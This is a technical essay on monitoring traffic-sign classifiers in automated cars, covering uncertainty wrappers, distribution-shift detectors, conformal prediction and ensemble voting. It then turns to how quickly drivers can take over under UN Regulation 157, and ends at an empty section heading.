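Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, developed the uncertainty wrapper. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced it in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, with traffic signs as the example. The wrapper leaves the classifier unchanged and does not use information about its internal workings. It estimates the chance of an error from how often the classifier has been wrong in similar conditions.

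The wrapper covers three sources of error, which Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence* calls model fit, data quality and scope compliance. Building and using one takes five steps:

1. The developer chooses quality factors that make signs harder to read, such as rain, darkness, motion blur or a dirty lens, and a way to measure each one. Rain could come from a rain sensor or from a network trained to recognise it.
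2. A decision tree learns to split labelled images by these factors into groups with similar error rates.
3. The developer runs new, representative images through the tree, counts the classifier's errors in each group and calculates an upper bound on the group's true error rate.
4. A scope model estimates the probability that the car is outside the conditions the classifier was built for, for example from its GPS position.
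5. On the road, the tree assigns each new image to a group, and the wrapper combines that group's bound with the scope probability.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, illustrate the result with a network that gives the same label, "speed limit 50", in three situations, using bounds meant to hold with 99.99% confidence. In dry weather in Mannheim, the wrapper puts the chance of an error below 0.3%. The bound rises to 2.1% at the same place in rain of about 7 mm an hour, and to 100% in New York, which is outside the intended area. If a wrong label is 100 times as bad as asking the human, and the human is always right, the car should ask when the chance of an error exceeds 1%. It would then accept the label in dry weather and ask in the rain.

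#### Adding the chance of being out of scope

Let u be the bound for the group and s the probability that the input is out of scope. The combined bound is

$$P(\text{error}) \le u(1-s) + s$$

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) derive this by assuming that the classifier is always wrong outside its scope. They assume this worst case because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

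In their example, a component may overlook at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning. If the car never leaves the intended scope, a test on 100,000 images of stop signs must produce fewer than 149 misses to show this with 99.99% confidence. If there is a 0.05% chance that the car is out of scope, because Germany has redesigned the sign or the car has crossed into France, that leaves about 0.15% for ordinary misses, and the number allowed in the test falls to roughly 105. The chance of being out of scope, s, usually can't be estimated from statistics alone, so they suggest a cautious expert estimate that draws on fleet data and rises over time as roads and signs change.

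The formula also shows how unseen signs make the wrapper less useful. Suppose 1% of the signs on a route belong to no known class. If the wrapper can't identify them, s is 0.01 for every sign, and even the dry-weather group has a bound of 1.3%. With a limit of 1%, the car would hand every sign to a human. If the developer leaves unseen signs out of s, an unseen sign in Mannheim on a dry day gets the same 0.3% bound as a familiar one.

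GPS doesn't solve this, because an unseen sign can stand on any street in the intended area. The scope model would need a test of the image itself, such as the feature-distance detectors. Without such a test, the wrapper covers only misreadings of known signs. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used wrappers to check a blood-cell classifier in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*. They mention an out-of-distribution test as a possible scope factor but didn't build one.

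#### Jumps between groups

An engineer can read the tree and check whether its groups make sense, which is hard to do with a neural network. But a tiny change can move an image into a different group. In an example by Gerber and colleagues, raising a factor from 4.49 to 4.52 increases the estimated chance of an error from 10% to 60%. If a tree splits signs at a distance of 15 metres, the system could start or stop requesting human help as the car crosses that distance.

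They tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrians. Random forests, which average the results of many trees, looked the most promising, but all five were harder to interpret and took longer to run.

### How many error-free signs a low bound takes

Suppose the classifier makes no errors on the n test images in a group. Its true error rate p may still be above zero. If the images are independent, the probability of seeing no errors is

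$$(1-p)^n$$

This probability shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to a small number α, because a higher error rate would have produced at least one error with a probability above 1 − α. Setting the expression equal to α and solving for p gives

$$p = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. To claim an error rate below 0.1%, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

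independent images without an error, or about 3,000. The table gives the numbers for other claims:

| Claimed error rate | Error-free images, 95% confidence | Error-free images, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 688 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1% requires 2,995 images if the classifier makes no errors, and about 4,740 if it makes one. Each group of images must meet this requirement separately. A car that passes 120 relevant signs an hour passes 3,000 in 25 hours. If only 1% of them belong to a group such as "heavy rain at night", collecting 3,000 images for that group takes about 2,500 hours of driving. Splitting the images into more groups makes the conditions within each group more alike, but it also raises the upper bounds on the error rates because each group has fewer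 images.

### Why thirty frames are not thirty samples

A camera can record 30 frames of one sign within seconds, so 3,000 images may come from only 100 signs. Those frames often share the same error, as with the overexposed diamond in the German benchmark. If all the frames of a sign succeed or fail together, the developer has 100 independent samples, and the bound at 95% confidence is 3% instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent images would give.

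The same problem arises when a car combines frames on the road. If each frame has a 10% chance of being misread and the errors are independent, the chance of misreading all three frames is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If a smear on the sign causes the error, all three frames are misread, so the chance is still 10%.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built a wrapper that takes this into account. They started with 1,307 recordings of German signs and added nine simulated defects, including rain, haze, backlight and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. The car takes a majority vote over the frames so far, and the newest frame breaks ties. A second decision tree then uses four more factors:

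- the share of frames that agree with the winning label
- the number of frames so far
- the number of different labels among them
- the summed certainty of the frames that agree.

The vote reduced the average error rate over ten frames from 7.89% to 5.57%, and the rate at the tenth frame was 3.69%. The table compares ways of estimating the chance that the voted label is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and what happened. Overconfidence is how far the estimates understate the real error rate. Lower values are better for both measures.

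| Estimate for the voted label | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the frames' error estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Take the highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper with the four added factors | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the estimates produced by far the most overconfidence, as expected if errors repeat from frame to frame. Taking the highest estimate almost never produced overconfidence but exaggerated the risk in most cases. The wrapper did best on both measures. Two of its four added factors, the share of agreeing frames and the summed certainty, were enough to reach its best Brier score.

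The wrapper gave its lowest error bound, 0.72%, in 65.9% of cases, at a stated confidence of 99.9%. If a designer set the error limit just above 0.72%, the car could use the label in about two-thirds of cases. In the rest, it would have to wait for another frame, slow down or ask a human.

The stated confidence is probably too high. The images used to calculate the bounds came from only 392 physical signs, each copied into 28 simulated settings. In the worst case, where the classifier gets either all images of a sign right or all of them wrong, even a perfect record on the 392 signs would not support a bound below 1.7%. The different settings make the images partly independent, so the right figure lies between 1.7% and the reported bound, and the estimates held up on a separate set of test signs. All the test images were within the intended scope, and Groß and colleagues left out the scope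 model, so the results don't cover unseen signs.

#### Using the bound

A wrapper only estimates uncertainty, and another component has to act on the estimate. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, describe an "uncertainty supervisor" that substitutes a safe default when the estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In their example, which concerns the distance between vehicles in a platoon, the default is the worst-case road grip. For a speed sign, the default could be the lowest plausible speed limit or a request to a human.

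The limit on uncertainty can also depend on the situation, since a slow-moving car can tolerate more. Citing the car-safety standard ISO 26262, they caution that a developer shouldn't divide driving into situations so narrow that the safety requirement for each becomes inappropriately low.

### SafeML II: comparing recent images with the training data

*Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) presents SafeML II, which checks whether a group of images differs from the training images and is designed to work with any classifier. Before deployment, the developer stores the distribution of each pixel's red, green and blue brightness across the training images of each sign class. On the road, the system collects a buffer of images (15 in the paper's test), the classifier labels them, and the system compares their distributions with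 those stored for the assigned class.

Let F(x) be the share of training images in which a pixel has a brightness of x or less, and G(x) the same share for the recent images. Two of the five distances they use are

$$\text{Kolmogorov–Smirnov} = \max_x |F(x)-G(x)|, \qquad \text{Wasserstein} = \int |F(x)-G(x)|\,dx$$

If a pixel had a brightness of 100 in every training image and 110 in every recent one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would be 1 and the Wasserstein distance 10. If the recent brightness were 200, the Wasserstein distance would be 100 but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would still be 1, so only the Wasserstein distance shows how large the change is. To exclude differences that could be due to chance, the system resamples the data 1,000 times and ignores any distance with a p-value of 0.05 or more.

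The system converts the distance into a confidence level and chooses one of three actions:

- **Continue.** If confidence is above a preset threshold, the car accepts the label and stores a report.
- **Gather more data.** If confidence is slightly below the threshold, by about 5% in their example, the car takes more images or checks a map or nearby vehicles.
- **Call a human.** If confidence is far below the threshold, the driver decides. In a car without a steering wheel, a person in a control centre would take over.

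#### Tests on German signs

In the main test, a classifier with an overall accuracy of 97.97% misread 15 of 450 images of the 60 km/h sign. The distances showed where the misread images differed from the training images, mostly in the middle of the sign. Aslansefat and colleagues also used the distances to estimate the classifier's accuracy on five safety-critical signs. The estimate based on the Wasserstein distance was the closest for three of them. For the yield sign, the statistical bound from the original uncertainty wrapper was closer. The researchers don't report how often the car would have called a human or how many of those calls would have been necessary.

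In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) address two gaps in the method, how to size the buffer and how to choose the threshold. They calculate the buffer size from the number of samples needed to detect a difference reliably. For recognising driving styles in a driving simulator, this came to 120 samples, or four seconds of data. They base the threshold on the distances of examples the classifier got wrong during development.

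They also left one German sign class out of training, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 99.73% to 97.5%, so most of its errors were on that class. When they used features from the network's last layer instead of raw pixels, a suitable threshold completely separated the images the classifier labelled correctly from those it labelled wrongly.

This is encouraging evidence on unseen signs, but the test compared groups that the researchers had already sorted into right and wrong, which a car can't do. If one image in a buffer of 15 differs from the training data by 100 brightness levels and the others match the training data, the Wasserstein distance is only about 7. If the buffer holds frames of a single sign, the images all resemble each other, so their distribution may differ from that of the varied training images even when the sign is familiar. Waiting for 15 separate signs of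 the same class could take an hour or more.

SafeML II therefore suits lasting changes, such as a dirty lens, a faulty camera or a drive into a country with different signs. It can catch misreadings that such changes cause, but may miss a single unseen sign. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that the buffer makes it hard to handle sudden changes, and that the method can't be used when the driver has too little time to decide.

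A car could also combine the monitor's result with other information. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) feeds SafeML's result for a German sign into a Bayesian network that estimates the current risk, along with the distance between vehicles, their speed and the accuracy of the sensors. The same doubtful classification could then raise the estimate more when the car ahead is close.

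### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. It works with any trained model, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The car can act if the set has one label, but if it contains both "30" and "80", the car can ask a human which of the two the sign shows.

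Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applied it to German signs. Their network places images of the same sign close together. For each possible label, they find the training images nearest to the new one and count how many have a different label. This count measures how strange the new image would be as an example of that label. They then calculate the share of calibration images, which the network has not trained on, that are at least as strange:

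$$p_j = \frac{\text{calibration images at least as strange as the new image with label } j}{\text{all calibration images}}$$

A label joins the set if its $p_j$ is above the accepted error rate ε. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration images and, of the ten nearest training images, eight show "80" and two show "30":

| Label | Neighbours with a different label | Calibration images at least as strange | p |
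|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 60 | 0.060 |
| 30 | 8 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Any other | 10 | 1 | 0.001 |

With ε = 0.01, the set contains only "80". With ε = 0.002, it contains "80" and "30". With ε = 0.1, it is empty, because even "80" counts as an unusually poor match.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new image and the calibration images is equally probable. If this holds, the new image, paired with its true label, is equally likely to land at any rank when the images are sorted by strangeness. It therefore has about a 1% chance of being among the strangest 1%, which is the only case where the set leaves out the true label.

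An unseen sign breaks this assumption because its class was absent from the calibration images, so its true label can never be in the set. If the sign looks unlike everything in the training data, its neighbours may have many different labels and the set may be empty, which gives the car a reason to ask a human. But an unseen 60 sign whose ten nearest neighbours are all 80 signs has a strangeness of zero for "80". The label "80" is then in the set at any ε below 1, and given the calibration figures in the table, it is the only label unless ε is below 0.001.

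Consecutive frames break exchangeability too. Boursinos and Koutsoukos chose ε = 0.017, the lowest value at which no validation image got a set with more than one label. The error rate was 1.7% on individual frames drawn at random, matching ε, but 5.6% on complete recordings of signs. The random frames were also easier to classify, since other frames of the same physical signs were in the training data. A car usually passes signs that its developers never photographed, so 5.6% is the more realistic figure.

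Their remedy is to keep taking frames until several in a row give the same single label. Requiring three or five matching frames generally lowered the error rate but delayed the decision. When they set ε below 0.003, the system never reached a decision. A car would therefore need a time limit after which it slows down or asks a human.

The stated probability is an average over all signs and over all the calibration sets that a developer might have collected, but a car uses only one of those sets. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee for the single predictor that a developer has.

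With 100 calibration images and a target of 99%, the method can reject a label only if the new image is stranger than all 100. None of the calibration images then counts as an error, so the formula for groups without errors gives an upper bound of 3% on the true error rate at 95% confidence, three times the 1% the developer asked for.

### Voting weighted by severity

Several classifiers can check one another if they make different mistakes. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 and gave more weight to the networks that made fewer dangerous errors.

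They first rated every possible confusion between two German signs. A harmless one, such as reading "pedestrian crossing" as "school crossing", scores 0. A minor one scores 1. One that could cause a serious accident, such as reading 30 as 80, scores 10. A network's risk is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by how often the confusion occurs:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,P_{ij}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the score for reading sign i as sign j, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of all test images with that confusion. Each network's weight is inversely proportional to its risk. The weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0. The system multiplies each network's confidences by its weight, adds the results for each label and chooses the label with the highest total.

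Suppose AlexNet gives "80" a confidence of 0.9, VGG16 gives it 0.4 and EfficientNetB0 gives it 0.3, with the remaining confidence in each case going to "30". With equal weights, "80" wins by 0.53 to 0.47, but with the safety weights, "30" wins by 0.59 to 0.41.

They used half of the German test images to set the weights and the other half, 6,315 images, to compare the methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Serious errors | Minor errors |
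|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Average confidence, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Average confidence, safety weights | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The safety weights gave the fewest serious errors, but a difference of six could be due to a few difficult signs that appear in several images. The majority vote was also at a disadvantage because it used AlexNet's label when all three networks disagreed, and AlexNet was the least accurate. In a car, a three-way disagreement would be a good reason to ask a human.

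Some of the ratings are questionable. For example, reading a stop sign as "go right" or "danger" scores 0, although a car that makes this mistake may drive into a junction without stopping. The number of errors counted as serious depends on these ratings, so developers would need to review them before using them.

The ratings also affect only how much each network's vote counts overall, so they don't favour the more cautious label when the vote is close. A developer could use the same ratings to do that, by calculating the expected loss of each action from the combined confidences.

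Voting can catch misreadings of known signs when the networks make different errors. All three use the same list of labels, so none can correctly label an unseen sign. They might give it different labels, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this. Networks trained on the same images can also fail together. When the researchers altered the test images with a strong attack, the accuracy of each network fell from at least 94% to between 47% and 57%. They report that the combined system was more robust than single networks, but when an attack makes every network less accurate, agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right.

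### Looking for signs that the detector missed

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, built a monitor for the case in which there is no box to classify. They noticed that when a detector misses a sign, its internal layers often still respond strongly at that spot, but the final score is too low to produce a box. The monitor works in three steps:

1. It combines the detector's internal responses into a map of the image and marks the areas with strong responses where the detector drew no box.
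2. For each area, it collects the strongest response in each of 4,640 internal channels.
3. A small network uses these numbers to decide whether the area contains a missed sign or something else.

Lowering the detector's threshold would be a poor substitute. At the usual setting, the detector missed 25% of the signs in ordinary Belgian test images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. To bring the miss rates in rain and fog down to 25%, the researchers would have had to accept every box the detector proposed, including all the false ones.

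They trained the monitor on Belgian images only. The table shows the share of its alarms that were correct when they set it to catch 80% of the missed signs:

| Test images | Ordinary weather | Simulated rain | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian | 90.0% | 89.1% | 76.5% |
| German | 90.8% | 83.0% | 79.3% |

A separate image classifier that looked for missed signs among the detector's rejected boxes reached only 49% on the Belgian images in ordinary weather. The monitor also worked about as well on German roads as on Belgian ones, which suggests it learned something general about how this detector fails.

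The 80% figure includes only missed signs that left a strong response inside the detector. The monitor can't detect missed signs that left no such response, and the figure excludes them. Even if every missed sign left one, 5% of all signs would still go unnoticed in ordinary weather and 12% in fog.

The alarms would also be less reliable with a better detector. For every 100 signs, this detector missed 25, and the monitor caught at most 20 of those while raising about two false alarms. The Qualcomm system described earlier missed about 0.5 in 100. If false alarms stayed as frequent, only about 15% of the monitor's alarms would be for signs the detector had missed. The monitor might raise fewer false alarms with a better detector, but the researchers tested only one detector.

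Rahman and colleagues suggest that the detector should first recheck the place that caused the alarm, and that the car should ask a human to take control if alarms become more frequent. A false alarm matters less when it only triggers a recheck. A rising number of alarms could also indicate fog or a dirty lens before the car misses an important sign. The monitor can find an unseen sign that the detector overlooked, but it can't identify which sign it is. It learned to recognize only missed traffic signs, so it offers no protection against a mattress or a flooded lane.

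## Handing control to the driver in the seat

When a threshold or monitor triggers a request for a human to take over, the driver has to stop what they are doing, look up, understand the traffic and act. A Level 3 driver may have been reading or watching a film, so this takes several seconds at best. At motorway speed, that is too slow for the driver to answer most questions about individual signs.

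### The takeover sequence

The main international rules, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), cover automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control the car's speed on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, an amendment has allowed up to 130 km/h if the system can also change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

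A takeover under these rules has five steps:

1. The system recognises that it can't continue. For a planned event, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway, it must ask early enough that the car could still stop before that point without the driver's help. For an unplanned event, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The car alerts the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and suspends any film or game on its built-in screens. It keeps driving and may slow down.
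3. Within four seconds, it escalates the alert, which must now include vibration.
4. The driver takes hold of the wheel. The system switches off once it confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road ahead. The driver can also override it by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.
5. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop by itself, no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². It heads for the safest stopping place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

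The car therefore keeps driving during the ten seconds, and it must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) note in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* that Mercedes-Benz also gives drivers ten seconds. Carmakers have been slow to use the full speed range. In 2025, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked at up to 95 km/h on German motorways and BMW's Personal Pilot L3 at up to 60 km/h. The regulation also lets each country decide what drivers may do while the system is on. Great Britain keeps its own list of approved self-driving vehicles, and the Vehicle Certification Agency describes this list in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

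### Why a single sign can't wait for the driver

Suppose a speed-limit sign becomes legible at 80 metres. The table compares the time until the car passes the sign with the distance a full takeover sequence needs if the driver never responds.

| Speed | Time to pass the sign | Distance in 10 s | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 5.8 s | 139 m | 24 m | 163 m |
| 95 km/h | 3.0 s | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
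| 130 km/h | 2.2 s | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, the car passes the sign with almost eight of the ten seconds left, so a driver who looks up after three seconds is too late to read it. Detecting signs earlier helps only a little. The Qualcomm system starts searching for signs at 200 metres, a distance the car covers in only 5.5 seconds at this speed.

At 50 km/h, a driver who is already watching the road could answer a simple question before the car reaches the sign, but the car would still get there in less than ten seconds. Under the UN rules, these systems can't operate on ordinary city streets, so a car using one at 50 km/h is probably in a motorway traffic jam.

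A takeover is also a clumsy way to resolve doubt about a speed-limit sign, because the driver has to take over all the driving just to supply one number. If slowing down is safe, the car can usually keep control and assume the lowest plausible limit instead.

### What the driver can take over in time

Takeover requests suit conditions that are known well in advance and last for a while. If a map shows roadworks 2 km ahead, a car travelling at 130 km/h will reach them in 55 seconds. It must make the request at least 524 metres before the roadworks so that it can still stop in time if the driver is asleep. The same applies to the end of the motorway or of the mapped area.

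Roadworks that aren't on the map are harder, and the regulation gives road construction as an example of an unplanned event. If the car first recognises the cones at 200 metres and needs 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², it has about one second before it must start braking, so it can't wait for the driver. The regulation allows the car to slow down during the transition and requires it to be able to stop by itself for a blocked lane. The driver then takes over a slow or stationary car, which is much easier.

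A handover at roadworks depends on the car recognising them. Waymo's recalls in 2026 included cars that drove past ramp-closure signs without recognising them, and a Level 3 car with the same fault would not alert its driver.

### How long drivers take

The most cited figures come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies produced 520 average takeover times, measured from the request or hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres in that time, so a typical driver would first touch the controls after passing the sign in the example.

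Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and they took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. The slowest average came from a study with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had no reason to hurry, so a long takeover time does not necessarily mean that a driver was unable to respond sooner.

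Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe. Only five of the studies used real cars, and the reported averages left out drivers who never responded. Crashes also depend on the slowest drivers, and an average gives little information about them.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as taking over. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), Liang, Calvert and van Lint review 100 articles and find that some studies measure the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others measure the time until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. The time to get hands back on the wheel barely changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is mostly a reflex, so researchers who measure only this could conclude that heavy traffic makes no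 difference.

Regaining full control takes longer still. According to the Swedish university Chalmers, drivers in real traffic needed 15 seconds after a request before they watched the road as much as they do when driving manually. A car at 130 km/h covers 542 metres in that time. Some drivers responded by looking at the instrument panel instead of the road.

The best evidence for the ten-second rule is *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023), in which 30 people each received four requests on public roads. All of them switched off the automation within ten seconds. This is reassuring, but with no failures among 30 people, up to 9.5% of drivers could still miss the deadline (at 95% confidence). The automation had also been driving for only five or six minutes before the requests, and in 38% of cases the driver was already looking at the road ahead, so the result may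 not apply to a driver who has dozed off after an hour.

### Quick responses that end badly

In the simulator experiment by Liang and colleagues, 57 drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself. Each driver took over nine times at 100 km/h, with a crash blocking the lane seven seconds ahead. Nobody crashed, but drivers braked harder and felt less safe in heavier traffic, and they generally wanted more than seven seconds to take over.

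Drivers did best when they had five or six seconds left after taking control. The researchers therefore propose adding a buffer of 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. A driver predicted to need two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to need six would get 11.3, which is more than the UN minimum.

Everyone in the experiment had seven seconds, so the drivers with five or six seconds left were those who had taken over in one or two. The experiment shows that these fast drivers did well, but not that a slow driver would do as well with more time.

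Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, gave drivers eight seconds to take over and got a much worse result. Their simulated car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h while the driver read a text on a side screen. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and three seconds after the takeover request the first was in the driver's blind spot. Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 collided, usually with the first of the two faster cars.

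These drivers had enough time to stop. The obstacle was 244 metres away, and stopping from 110 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 117 metres, so a driver could have looked around for four seconds and still stopped in the same lane without braking hard. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed a lot and let both cars pass. Successful drivers also remembered the surrounding vehicles better afterwards.

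The researchers chose this scenario because it had split drivers roughly in half in an earlier study, so 44% isn't an estimate of the crash rate on real roads. But the result does show a gap in protection. A car that follows the UN rules would brake for the stationary vehicle by itself, but that no longer helps once the driver has taken over and steers left.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected data on 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before.

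The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, because a shrinking gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Half of the conflicts were over within about two seconds, but roughly a quarter lasted more than five. A system that counts the takeover as complete when the driver touches the brake stops measuring too early.

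Wang and Zhou suggest that collision-avoidance systems should keep checking the gap while the driver's braking builds up. Linda Pipkorn, who worked on the Chalmers research, argues that the automation should preferably remain responsible for some time after it switches off. The UN rules provide only some of this support. They keep emergency braking active and let steering support fade out gradually, but they forbid the car from switching automatically to another system that continuously steers or controls speed.

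*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, less stable lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This could be because drivers react fastest when a situation is already dangerous, but the evidence is mixed. The meta-analysis associates urgent requests with longer takeover times and heavy traffic with shorter ones, while Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in both cases. These conflicting results call for caution in predicting how long a particular driver will need. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) points out that even a driver who responds quickly may handle the car badly.

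### When the car doesn't ask

The UN regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand over control. It fails to do so when the classifier is wrong but confident. If the classifier reads a 60 sign as 80 with a confidence of 0.99, the car speeds up without asking the driver to take over, and a Level 3 driver has no duty to notice the error. Unless a map or a monitor catches the mistake, the car can keep using the wrong limit until the next sign.

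At Level 2, the driver is supposed to catch such errors. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two crashes from 2022 in which the driver did not. In one, a car left the motorway on a curved ramp without slowing down, and its assistance switched off without warning before the car hit the guardrail. In the other, a car approached a roadworks zone with cones, signs and a lit construction vehicle, gave no warning, braked and swerved too late, and hit the vehicle. The researchers blame both the missing warnings and the drivers' over-reliance on the system.

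Li and colleagues tested two Level 2 cars on a track with sharp curves and stationary obstacles. Neither car issued a takeover request, although the curves and obstacles were known to be dangerous. From the warnings that did appear, they calculated that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. Only two drivers took part, both experienced and fully briefed, so ordinary drivers would probably need longer.

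The car may also fail to register the hazard. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of these, that vehicle was visible in the video but was missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. The recordings don't show which component was at fault. Because the dataset contains only cases in which the driver took over, it doesn't measure how often drivers fail to notice the hazard.

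#### Why drivers stop checking

Drivers get little practice at catching errors when errors are rare. Suppose a system misreads one sign in 1,000 and the car passes 120 signs an hour. A driver who checks every reading would find one mistake in about eight hours. With a classifier that made a tenth as many errors, the driver would find one in about 83 hours, and would be even less likely to be checking when it happened. This would partly offset the safety gain from the better classifier.

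A study by the German testing company DEKRA and Dresden University of Technology found that a secondary task made it harder for drivers to detect system errors, and that trust in the automation was also important (*Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving*, 2024). Even people whose job is to watch the road lose attention, as the safety driver in the Tempe crash did.

Road signs are especially easy to miss because they are visible so briefly. In the Swedish road study, drivers were looking away from the road ahead when 62% of the requests came. If signs appear at similarly random moments, a Level 3 driver would often be looking away when one came into view, and at 130 km/h would have 2.2 seconds to look up. To catch a misreading, the driver would also have to compare the sign with the number on the dashboard.

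### Would it help to show the car's uncertainty?

One response to overtrust is to display the car's confidence level, so that drivers know when to pay attention. This could give them a few seconds to prepare before a takeover request. The display can't reveal an error made with high confidence, because it would rely on the same confidence score that failed to trigger a request.

In the earlier threshold example, which used 1,000 invented sign readings, a display that marked every reading below 0.90 as uncertain would mark 200 signs, 70 of them misread. It would present another 37 misread signs as reliable. A driver who used to check every sign might start checking only the marked ones, and would then miss those 37. Experiments on such displays should therefore measure how many unmarked errors drivers catch, as well as how fast they respond to marked signs.

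The position of the display also matters, because some drivers already look at the instrument panel when they should be looking at the road. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres in each second the driver spends reading a gauge. A sound or vibration doesn't require the driver to look away from the road, but it carries less information.

European speed-assistance systems show a question mark beside an assumed limit, a simple and widespread way to display uncertainty. The European road test requires the right limit for only 90% of the distance, so a system could pass while being wrong for 10 km in every 100 km.

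That standard is tolerable for a system that advises a driver who is also reading the signs. The driver can ignore a wrong number, though someone who gets many false warnings may switch the system off. In a Level 3 car, the same error would directly set the car's speed, and the driver might be watching a film and not notice. Letting a sign reader control a car requires much stronger evidence than a pass on the speed-assistance test.

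### The cost of needless requests

Takeover requests that come too early can look like false alarms, and drivers may then decide not to respond, according to research cited by Liang and colleagues. A cautious developer who has the car ask more often could run into this problem. In their review, they conclude that giving drivers more time improves takeovers up to a point, but that too much time makes them worse.

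Under the UN rules, if the driver ignores a false alarm, the car may start braking to a stop after ten seconds, possibly in a motorway lane, and the driver can't use the system again until they have restarted the engine. Responding is also risky, because every takeover puts a distracted person in control of a moving car. The deferral threshold has to account for both risks, which at motorway speed far outweigh the few seconds it takes to read a sign.

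### Checking that someone can respond

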